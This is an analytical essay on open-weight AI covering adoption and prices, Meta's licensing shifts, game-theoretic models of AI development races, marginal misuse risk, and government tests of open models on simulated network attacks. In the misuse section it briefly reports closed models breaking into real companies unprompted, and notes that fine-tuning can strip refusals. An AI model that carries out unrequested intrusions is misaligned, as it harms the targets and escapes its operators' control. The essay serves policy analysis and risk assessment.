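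A short lag between closed and open models is good evidence that benefits spread quickly, but weak evidence that openness speeds up research, because open developers may be using methods that closed developers paid to discover. Open developers can also train their models on the outputs of stronger closed models, which is called distillation. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of this. If distillation explains much of the catching up, open models would improve more slowly whenever closed laboratories spent less.

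Projects that built on each other provide better evidence. The non-profit LAION published collections of up to five billion captioned images, which other groups used to train open image models, including Stable Diffusion. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public*, report that the community-built models of this period matched or beat similar models from closed laboratories when they came out. Small groups would probably not have got so far if each had needed to collect its own data, though nobody can test this.

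### Prices and use

Open models cost much less than closed models of similar ability. At the start of September 2026, Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's main index, at 60% of the price. The gap with Claude Fable 5 was two points, and the open model cost 30% as much. Mozilla used list prices per million tokens, so the saving on a real task could be smaller if the open model needs more tokens to finish it.

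According to Mozilla's figures, the lowest price of a model about as good as GPT-4 fell roughly 60-fold in 45 months, or about threefold a year. Competition from open models probably contributed, since any hosting company can offer the same weights at a lower price. But chips and software also improved over that period, and the figures don't separate the causes. Some prices have also risen. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its charges for output between 2.3-fold and 4.6-fold. Weights cost almost nothing to copy, but somebody still has to pay for the computing power used to run the model.

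Many developers have switched at least some of their work to open models. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. By Mozilla's count, eight of its ten most-used models by number of tokens in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight came from Chinese companies. This count is a poor guide to the whole market because OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models and prices, and because it leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT or buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

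A survey gives a broader picture. In May 2026 Mozilla and the research firm SlashData questioned 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* gives these results:

| | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who use them | 79% | 71% |
| Users who have reached the pilot stage | 60% | 65% |
| Users who run them in production | 51% | 63% |

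Half of the developers use both kinds. The 12-point gap in production use comes from the last row, where each percentage covers only that kind's own users. Across everyone in the survey, the gap is smaller, with about 40% running an open model in production and about 45% running a closed one.

Users of open models complain more about running them than about their quality. In Mozilla's breakdown, 27% named the cost of computing infrastructure as a challenge, 24% named maintenance, and 17% said the models weren't good enough. Large companies put closed models into production more often than small ones (73% against 54%), while the rate for open models barely changes with company size. SlashData concludes that a lack of money or expertise isn't holding open models back, and that better tools would help more. This is plausible, but large companies may also prefer a supplier that signs a contract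 and has security certifications.

Some benefits of open models don't show up in price comparisons. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that after an OpenAI model broke into the AI-sharing site Hugging Face, the site defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restricted cybersecurity work.

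The most capable models still tend to be closed. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in his newsletter, Interconnects, that closed models keep making new kinds of valuable work possible, and that open models then make the same work cheap. On this account, users gain from having both, but open developers depend on closed developers to find these uses first.

### Meta's return to open weights

Meta had been the best-known American advocate of open models with its Llama series. After Llama's performance disappointed, it turned to closed models, as Seol Rae-on (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24. Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a personal computer. Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, reports that it has 30 billion parameters and is released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

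Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained the decision the same day in an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, which argues for distributing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) widely instead of centralising it. Zuckerberg also wants American companies to lead in open models, where Chinese ones are ahead. Chan reports that he defends distillation too, on the principle that people may "learn from anything you can observe".

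Meta also had good commercial reasons to give models away. It was behind OpenAI and Anthropic, so it had less to lose by doing so and more to gain from weakening its competitors' hold on customers. Its later releases fit this explanation. On 15 October it released the weights of the much larger Muse Spark Open, which *Introducing Muse Spark Open* (Meta, 2026) called the most capable American open-weight model to date. But *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) points out that Meta had launched its closed Muse Wonder models only days earlier. Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is probably a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, and Meta had already moved on to version 1.3.

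The larger model also has a much stricter licence. Companies that earn more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta to deploy it, products must display the words "Built with Muse", and users must accept Meta's rules on permitted uses. The conditions also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether developers can safely train other models on them. Lambert expects many people to ignore the licence, though lawyers at cautious companies probably won't.

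According to Raschka, Amazon's Ergo had overtaken Muse Spark Open by 3 December as the leading American open-weight model and was about six months behind the closed frontier. Open models complement Amazon's business of renting out the computers people need to run large models.

### Who gains from open work?

Meta's reversals support one of the main criticisms of open AI, that it depends on companies that can stop releasing their models. Tan and colleagues warn that a company can withhold its next model or tighten the licence whenever it likes. The weights people have already downloaded are soon out of date because the field moves so fast. Alibaba has also kept some of its models closed. Epoch AI's data list a large Qwen3 model with open weights in July 2025, but Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, was available only as a paid service.

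When a company abandoned a traditional open source program, volunteers could continue the work on ordinary computers. Tan and colleagues argue that volunteers can't do the same with large AI models, because training one takes thousands of graphics processors for weeks or months. Even running one is difficult. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the top of the index.

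The same critics say that closed companies use the software, datasets and tests that volunteers create without having to publish anything in return. Coding assistants such as Claude Code may make this imbalance worse. A subscription is several times cheaper than using the same model through an open tool, so many open source programmers work inside the company's software. As they correct the assistant and explain what they want, they produce the kind of data that could improve the next closed model.

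Absorption does not in itself take anything away from the community, since programmers can still use an open tool after OpenAI has used it. It does harm if it gives closed companies a growing advantage, or if volunteers give up because others collect the rewards. Tan and colleagues show how both could happen, but they don't measure how much unpaid work has contributed to closed models or how many contributors have left.

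Their proposed remedy is public AI, in which governments and other public institutions pay for computing power, data, hosting and initial training. This has worked on a modest scale. BigScience trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer, and European groups have used public machines to train models for languages that companies neglect. But the European projects divided the computing power among themselves, and none had enough to build a leading model.

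### Do outside contributors speed up brain research?

Training Monty takes so little computation that an outsider can repeat the Thousand Brains Project's experiments without renting a data centre, and then change the learning method itself. The critics' best argument about language models, the cost of computing, therefore hardly applies to Monty. If progress in brain-inspired AI depends mainly on ideas and experiments, outside contributors should be able to do much more than adapt a finished product.

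Monty provides little evidence so far, because the project's count of code changes doesn't separate outsiders' work from the staff's. The number of outside changes to the learning method would be more informative, as would whether any outsider had improved Monty's results on the household objects. Monty has been public only since late 2024, so outsiders have had little time to make such contributions.

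OpenWorm's volunteers began trying to simulate a roundworm in 2011, with all their code in public. They have built useful tools, including a simulation of the worm's body moving through fluid, but not a program that behaves like a worm across its normal range of activities. More programmers would not have solved the main problem, which is missing data. Biologists published a map of the worm's wiring in 1986, but measuring what the map leaves out takes experiments on living worms, which volunteers can't do on a laptop.

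The best evidence that outsiders can speed up brain research comes from FlyWire, the project behind the 2024 map of an adult fly's brain. Researchers at Princeton ran tracing software on images that a team at Janelia had released, then put the result online for other scientists to correct. Nearly 300 researchers from more than 70 laboratories took part, along with volunteers from an online brain-mapping game. Laboratories typically corrected the neurons they wanted to study, and everybody could use the corrections. Researchers soon used the map to simulate the whole brain, and the simulation correctly predicted that activating certain neurons would make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed.

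FlyWire suited outside help unusually well. The work divided into small pieces, contributors could check each correction against the images, and they needed the finished map for their own research. A new theory of the neocortex is harder to divide up and much harder to check. FlyWire also still needed a wealthy institute to collect the images, which was an expensive first step. The case for sharing data is therefore stronger than the case for expecting a crowd to find the brain's learning algorithm. If Astera publishes its recordings promptly, it could help many laboratories that could never afford to make their own.

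The lag figures for language models measure how long it takes to build a comparable trained model, so they don't apply to brain-inspired AI. A competitor could copy a simple published algorithm much sooner, and might never find an unpublished one. Absorption is therefore a greater worry than it is for language models. The incentive problem is also worse, because Flourish might have little left to sell if it had to publish its "core algorithm".

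That is an argument against forcing every developer to be open, but it is a weak objection to Astera or the Thousand Brains Project. Both are non-profits doing fairly basic research, where Bostrom thinks publishing is most likely to help. They could still discourage private investment, as in Saint-Paul's model, but there is no sign of this yet. Investors backed Flourish about four months after Astera announced its programme of open research into much the same question.

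## Does openness make a race to general AI more dangerous?

Open release spreads the benefits of AI quickly, but Bostrom worries about its effect when several groups are close to building general AI. They might then race, giving up safety precautions to finish first. He thinks openness would encourage this by narrowing the gaps between competitors, and he considers it a more serious problem than openness speeding up AI progress. Formal models of racing support part of his argument, although in some of them a close race is safer than an uneven one.

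### Why a smaller lead could be dangerous

Bostrom's argument has four steps:

1. Developers differ in their algorithms, code, data and computing power. If they all share their algorithms and code, only data and computing power still separate them, so more developers end up close to the leader.
2. Some safety work may have to wait until a system is nearly finished, because the right controls depend on how that system works. In Bostrom's example, this work takes six months.
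3. A leader who is a year ahead can spend those six months and still finish first. A leader who is two months ahead can't, because a less careful competitor will overtake it.
4. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards, and the harder it is for them all to agree not to.

The risk grows quickly with the number of competitors. If each independently has a 10% chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is 27% with three competitors and 65% with ten.

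Controls that make a system less useful cause the same problem. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead could use the slow version while it looked for better controls or negotiated with its rivals, but a developer in a close race would lose by using it.

Open-weight language models trail closed ones by about four months, so a closed developer that stopped for six months could expect a free model to catch up. But openness can't be the only reason leads are short, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also close rivals and keep their best models closed.

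The argument applies mainly to the final stage. Bostrom thinks that anything a developer publishes long before then would probably have spread anyway, so a project could start open and close later. Nuclear physicists did roughly this. They published major findings on fission in ordinary journals until a bomb began to look achievable, and American scientists started concealing their results around 1940 (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023, *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*). But a developer who can close at any time hasn't really promised to share general AI with anyone.

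### What openness has in its favour

A close race makes it less likely that one group will end up with all the power or all the benefits. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. Bostrom accepts the point but doubts that many AI systems would keep the world safe by keeping each other in check. Developers who build on the same published code may all copy the same flaw. A cheap biological weapon with no good defence, for example, would also be harder to control in a world with many independent powers.

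Openness also lets outsiders help with safety. They could also help make the system more capable, so the two effects might cancel out, but Bostrom gives two reasons to expect safety to gain more. First, developers get more objective feedback about what a system can do than about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Second, safety benefits everyone, so outsiders with no commercial stake have more reason than the company to work on it. He adds that the second reason could work in reverse for an unusually careful developer, because less careful outsiders might dilute its work.

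A developer can get much of this benefit without publishing its algorithm. Bostrom calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided that it doesn't reveal too much about the rest of the system. That condition may be hard to meet, because a method for controlling a particular design could show competitors how the design works. General methods for testing and monitoring are much easier to share.

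Bostrom also favours openness about goals and governance. If competitors can see that they would still benefit from another developer's success, they have less reason to cut corners. But convincing them is difficult. Krakovna points out that outsiders can't easily verify how much technical information a company is sharing, and its intentions are surely harder to verify than its code. Bostrom therefore suggests arrangements that align the developers' interests, such as owning shares in each other.

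### Present people and future people

Bostrom's answer depends on whose interests count. If all future generations count as much as people alive today, the main aim should be to avoid existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Even a slightly better chance of a long future then matters far more than reaching general AI a few years earlier. On this view, Bostrom thinks a closer race is bad overall.

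If people alive today count for much more than future generations, openness looks better. Almost 1% of people alive today die every year, and some would live to benefit from superintelligence if openness brought it sooner. A close race would probably also spread the benefits more widely. Bostrom argues that getting some share of an enormously rich future matters far more to a person than the size of that share.

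Nine years later, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, put numbers on the interests of existing people. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it immediately carries a probability x of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when

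(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The threshold falls to 33% if the gain is only 20 years. When he allows safety to improve over time, waiting is often better, but usually for less than ten years.

The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the accelerationist position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The calculation leaves out everyone who might be born later, as Bostrom acknowledges, so it can't show whether the risk is worth taking overall.

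Bostrom's analysis doesn't clearly support openness either. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan for people alive today is to reach general AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. A developer needs enough of a lead to pause, and in a close race perhaps nobody has one.

### The racing model

The standard model of such a race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. It works as follows:

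- Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins by building the AI first.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e. Here e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's win is as bad as a disaster.

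Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the follower has to set its own safety just below s − d. Its expected payoff is then about s − d. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays when s − d > (1 − e)s, or s > d/e. The leader therefore chooses

s = min(1, d/e),

the highest safety level at which the follower has nothing to gain by overtaking. The table shows what openness could do to a leader with a lead of 0.2.

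| Effect of openness | Lead (d) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Cuts the lead only | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Cuts both by three quarters | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Cuts enmity by more than the lead | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0% |

Only the ratio of lead to enmity matters, so openness makes the race safer if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. Armstrong and colleagues list several ways to reduce enmity, including sharing technologies and discoveries, building trust, and merging into joint projects.

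Nobody has measured the lead or the enmity among real developers. But publishing a useful algorithm is almost certain to shorten the lead, whereas it reduces enmity only if rivals come to expect a share in the winner's success. Code by itself doesn't give them a share of the profits, let alone of any military advantage. There are also ways to reduce enmity without changing the lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model to study one of them, a commitment by developers to share extraordinarily large profits.

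Enmity (e) in this model depends on both how much a team dislikes its rival and how much it fears a disaster. Suppose a team values its own win at 10 points, a rival's at 0 and a disaster at −10. The rival's win is 10 points worse for the team than its own, out of the 20 points between the best and worst outcomes, so e = 0.5. If the team lowers its value for a disaster to −190, e falls to 10/200 = 0.05, although the team likes its rival no better than before.

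*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both consider losing control of AI bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they fear it less and are nearly equal in capability, both race. In other cases, the leader pauses while the weaker country races to catch up.

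*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, the catastrophe hurts both sides equally and cancels out of their decisions, so they race however bad it would be. The disagreement is about whether one country's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely. A country that expects its rival to build the same dangerous system anyway has no reason to stop out of fear.

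### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the risk for different numbers of teams and amounts of information. They spread the teams' capabilities evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is small, the teams are much alike and cutting safety is the easiest way to win. When μ is large, one team is often well ahead. With enmity at 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

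| What each team knows | μ = 0.5, two teams | μ = 0.5, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 78% | 86% | 3% | 1% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more risk. The exception is the middle row, where teams know only their own capability and risk falls from 3% to 1%. In that case weak teams take the most risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

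The race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities, because they can't discover that it is close. This argument against openness about capabilities assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck by making the chance of winning depend on the difference in scores multiplied by a number m, which they call decisiveness. At m = 6, a team that is ahead by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. As m becomes very large, the leading team always wins, and their results match the formula min(1, d/e).

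They find that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when the race is very decisive. In the case they plot, public knowledge is riskier above about m = 6 and safer below it, because leaders who learn they are well ahead can take more care.

During the Cold War, both openness and secrecy sped up races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in 1957, and the United States, which turned out to be close behind, sped up its own satellite programme. Soviet missile numbers were secret, and the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

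Recent work on companies supports the finding about the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect general AI to do them more harm than good. Each firm would suffer from a disaster whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three researchers work, giving each firm more resources can improve safety when there are few firms. Free code is one such resource, so sharing it among a few developers may be much safer than publishing it for everyone.

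### Do the assumptions hold?

In the racing model, each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit. In practice, safety work sometimes improves a product, because customers want a system that reliably follows instructions. A team has no reason to cut safety work that also helps it win.

The model also leaves out shared safety methods, but they are easy to add. If each unit of safety reduces capability by k units, the leader's safety becomes min(1, d/(ke)). With a lead d of 0.05 and enmity e of 0.5, safety is 0.1 when k = 1 but 0.4 when k = 0.25. Safety methods that cut k by three quarters would therefore offset a three-quarters cut in the lead caused by openness. This is a strong reason to publish such methods even when the system stays secret.

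Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) argue in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that when a technology becomes safer, competitors may respond by deploying more dangerous versions of it, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. In their model, this can cancel or even reverse the safety benefit when competitors aren't yet using the riskiest versions. Publishing safety methods is still likely to help, but it works best alongside some agreement on how to use them.

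They also find that a close race isn't always the most dangerous kind. When enmity is high and the weaker side is fairly capable, it may gamble on a risky system because it has no other way to win. The shared risk then falls if the weaker side catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, which fits this result, though companies or governments may behave quite differently from people playing a simple game. Openness could make such gambles less tempting by helping the weaker side keep up.

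The assumption of a single finish line is also doubtful. Developers earn money from each new system, and the danger may build up gradually. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate and benefits both firms. A disaster becomes possible whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, and it would end both firms' profits.

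Suppose racing together would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and getting ahead of safety research brings a constant risk of disaster. Both firms are better off keeping pace with safety research than racing forever if the risk is above 5% a year. For restraint to last, the risk must also be high enough that neither firm gains by breaking away.

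The firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, they can sustain restraint but can't race permanently, and at intermediate levels either can happen. Faster safety research makes restraint easier but doesn't rule out racing. In this model, if the leader pauses, its rival may catch up and then pause too, which is much more hopeful than the third step of Bostrom's argument. The model also supports the calls for slower development that several laboratory leaders made in 2026, at least if those leaders consider the danger large.

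Fudenberg and Koh favour openness about capabilities because a firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking away more tempting. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that transparency often helps. Both models are more realistic than one in which the highest score always wins. Developers should probably be open about what their systems can do, even if they keep secret how those systems work.

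Openness about designs also adds to the danger, because shared code makes firms' technologies more similar. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms with similar technologies are more likely to deploy too early. Their model also contains an opposite effect, in which firms hold back and let a rival discover the dangers first.

### Racing with a brain-inspired algorithm

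If general AI depends mainly on a short learning algorithm, publishing it could eliminate a lead almost immediately. It could also weaken the argument that openness prevents domination by a small group. Bostrom illustrates this with a simple model of discovery. Suppose a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each key idea within some period, so a team of ten has a 65% chance. If general AI needs three ideas and nobody publishes, the team is roughly 275 times as likely as the lone researcher to find all three. If two of the ideas are already public, the team is only 6.5 times as likely to find the last one.

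Openness therefore helps small groups most when one missing idea is the only obstacle and ordinary computers can run the result. If the system needs enormous computing power, openness helps governments and large companies more. Monty's low computing needs suggest that a system based on the neocortex could run on ordinary computers, but nobody knows how much computing power a general version would need.

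Brain-inspired projects have little reason to race for now. No one can say how much another year of work on cortical columns would improve the odds of success, so decisiveness is low, and Emery-Xu and colleagues predict that competitors in this position will take few risks to get ahead. That could change quickly if one group showed that its approach worked. The Thousand Brains Project and Astera can publish early research with little risk to safety, but they would be wise to decide in advance what result would make them stop publishing.

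## How much does releasing a model add to the risk of misuse?

Even if no developers were racing, a released model could still help criminals and hostile governments do harm. So can closed models, search engines and textbooks, so the useful question is how much harm a release adds. Open models can now attack simulated company networks largely by themselves, so the best answer for hacking in early 2024, "probably not much", is out of date. But closed models have also broken into real companies without any criminal asking them to.

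### What changes when the weights are public

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. More people can get open models, and users can customise them more freely and run them on their own machines. The developer can't withdraw them or see what people do with them. The same properties create both benefits and risks. For example, running a model locally lets a hospital use it without sending patient records to another company, but also lets a fraudster use it without the developer knowing.

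A chatbot's refusals come mostly from the later stages of its training. Anyone with the weights can train the model further, which can remove the refusals. Kapoor and colleagues point out that customers who fine-tune a closed model can sometimes remove its refusals too. But the developer of a closed model decides what fine-tuning to offer and can stop offering it.

A closed developer also handles every request, so it can block some of them and suspend accounts. It can't do this when someone runs a released model on their own computer, because it never receives the requests. Many people instead rent a hosted copy, and hosting companies could help with monitoring because they know which models they serve, although a determined attacker would avoid the companies that monitored use.

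Licences do little to prevent misuse. Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. The licence may deter a law-abiding competitor, but a criminal gang will ignore it. Delaying a release is easier to reverse than releasing too early, because a developer can't recall copies that others have already downloaded.

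### The marginal risk framework

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If criminals already carry out 1,000 successful break-ins a year, and a new open model would help them carry out 200 more but help defenders prevent 150, the release would add a net 50. Counting every break-in that involved the model would greatly overstate the marginal risk, since many of those criminals would have succeeded anyway.

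Kapoor and colleagues propose six questions for assessing any particular kind of misuse. They apply them to the automated search for vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that let an attacker in:

| Question | Their answer for vulnerability searches in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| What is the threat, and who poses it? | Lone hackers, small groups or governments use AI to find flaws in other people's software. |
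| How much risk exists without open models? | A lot. An attacker needs only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them, and free tools already automate part of the search. |
| What defences already exist? | Defenders protect systems in layers, search their own software for flaws, and pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report them. |
| What evidence is there of added risk? | They knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model. Closed models might not be much safer, because a developer can't easily tell an attacker from a security tester. |
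| How hard is it to defend against the added risk? | Fairly easy. AI can also test code and spot attacks, and defenders have better access to their own systems. |
| What is uncertain or assumed? | Defenders will keep their better access to the best tools and will use them, and more capable models won't greatly favour attackers. |

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) proposes a framework for assessing marginal risk, which is the risk that releasing a model adds beyond that of closed models and existing technology. The paper concludes that the marginal risk is low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop or even a phone, and images made this way have already hurt many people. The framework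 therefore doesn't automatically favour openness.

Kapoor and colleagues did show that much of the earlier research was weak. They checked seven studies of different kinds of misuse, and six left at least one question partly or wholly unanswered. Those studies could still be right about the danger, but they hadn't shown that open models added to it.

The framework doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, and it can't assess dangers that nobody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues also set aside the possibility of AI systems taking over. The assessment also depends on the choice of baseline. If ten successive releases each make attackers 5% more effective, every release looks harmless compared with the previous one, but together they make attackers 63% more effective. A developer should compare its model with what was available a few years ago as well as with last month's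 release.

### The case against releasing highly capable models

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accept that open source software has done much more good than harm, and that the same was true of most AI up to that time. They worry about future models that match or beat people across a wide range of mental tasks. Such a model might help someone make a biological weapon or disable critical infrastructure, and the harm could outweigh all the benefits of release.

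Publishing ordinary software tends to help defenders, because many people look for flaws and a repair can spread quickly. Seger and colleagues give four reasons to expect less of this from AI:

- Attackers can remove a model's safeguards and may be able to train in new dangerous abilities.
- Studying the weights can reveal weaknesses that attackers would otherwise have struggled to find.
- Research into a model's flaws is slow and expensive, and the flaws are often hard to fix.
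- The developer can't make anyone install an improved version, and a malicious user has a good reason not to.

The developer therefore has to test the model as released and also ask what a skilled person could turn it into. Seger and colleagues suggest staged or supervised release of such models for now. They don't want all of them kept closed forever, since society may develop better defences.

Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked a Canadian parliamentary committee whether a model that can discover drugs but might also help create a powerful bioweapon should be open source, according to openparliament.ca. He also said that developers should open every model that doesn't carry this kind of risk. But Brooks argues in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* that speculative risks are a poor reason to keep the best models closed, and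 warns of a "digital feudalism" in which people depend on services they can't inspect or change.

These positions are closer than they look. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some people who favour opening today's models may oppose opening future ones. Kapoor and colleagues want evidence of added risk for each threat, while Seger and colleagues worry about threats for which the evidence could arrive too late. The main disagreement is about who has to prove their case. Releasing a model and seeing what happens seems reasonable for email scams, because banks and email providers can adapt, but it is a much worse policy for anything that could start a pandemic.

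The evidence on biology has become less reassuring. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave people little help with biological attacks beyond what the internet already offered. Since then, models have overtaken PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions and troubleshooting laboratory work, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). This doesn't show that a novice could now make a weapon, which would also take practical skill and a laboratory. But the 2024 studies are no longer enough to establish that models add little to the risk.

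### What open models can now do for a hacker

There is more evidence about hacking, because testers can build a realistic company network and let a model attack it. AISI found that in 2023 models could do cybersecurity tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience, and that in 2025 they began completing tasks that usually require ten years' experience. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open models four to seven months behind the frontier in July 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

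That month AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on a simulated network. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 completed 17 steps of the attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the best open model for hacking, and 28.5 for the leading American models. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended companies on its own if someone directed it and gave it access to the network.

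Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest network. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 five months before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. Anthropic restricts who can use Mythos and watches for dangerous requests. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and the testers didn't need to trick or modify it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that each successful attack cost about $42, so the price of running such a large model is hardly an obstacle.

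These results undermine the 2024 answer to the framework's fourth question and cast doubt on the assumption that defenders will have better tools. Defenders with access to closed models still get a few months' head start, but The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that they have less time to prepare than before.

Defenders gain from open models too. Moonshot argues that these models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Hugging Face's use of an open model to defend itself in July shows how the safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders. But finding a flaw is only useful to a defender who can fix it. A small hospital with ageing software and no security staff probably won't scan its systems just because a free model can, but an attacker might use the model to scan them.

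It is therefore no longer safe to assume that the best open models add little to the risk of hacking, though nobody knows how much they add. AISI published its tests of K3.1 Pro's abilities in simulated networks only about five weeks after the model's weights became public. Tests like these can't show how many criminals will use the model, or how many of them would otherwise have used something else. Smith and colleagues cite research suggesting that many harms come less from openness than from how capable and widely available a model is, and popular closed models are widely available too.

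### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot had tried to make K3.1 Pro less useful to hackers. It removed cybersecurity material from the training data and from the exercises used in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. It kept general programming. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test, which asks models to exploit real software flaws:

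| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The released model, K3.1 Pro, failed twice as many tasks as the unfiltered version (19% against 9.5%). But it still improved on K3 by 47.7 points, compared with 57.2 for the unfiltered version, so filtering prevented only about a sixth of the gain. The likely reason is that hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, and much of what a model needs to repair a program is also useful for breaking it.

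The result is weaker evidence about filtering a model's data from the start. K3.1 Pro is K3 with a great deal of extra training, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains, so it would have kept most of any hacking knowledge K3 already had. Filtering the data before the original training might produce a larger drop. Filtering might also work better for biological weapons, which depend more on specialised facts that a model doesn't need for other tasks. Moonshot's experiment tested neither possibility.

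Filtering has one clear advantage over teaching a model to refuse, which leaves the knowledge in the model. An attacker who wants to undo filtering has to supply the missing knowledge. Moonshot's figures don't show how much work that would take. With a gap of 9.5 points, many attackers wouldn't bother to do it.

*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Moonshot's stated aim was not to release weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This rule measures marginal risk against the best closed models, and K3.1 Pro passes because Moonshot says it is still behind them. But the rule treats equally skilled models as equally dangerous even if one is monitored and the other can be downloaded, which is surely too generous to the downloadable one. K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek's open model on Moonshot's test, yet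 AISI found that K3.1 Pro was the first open model to reach Mythos 5's level. Attacking a whole network takes more persistence and planning than exploiting a single flaw, so one test can easily miss the risk a release adds.

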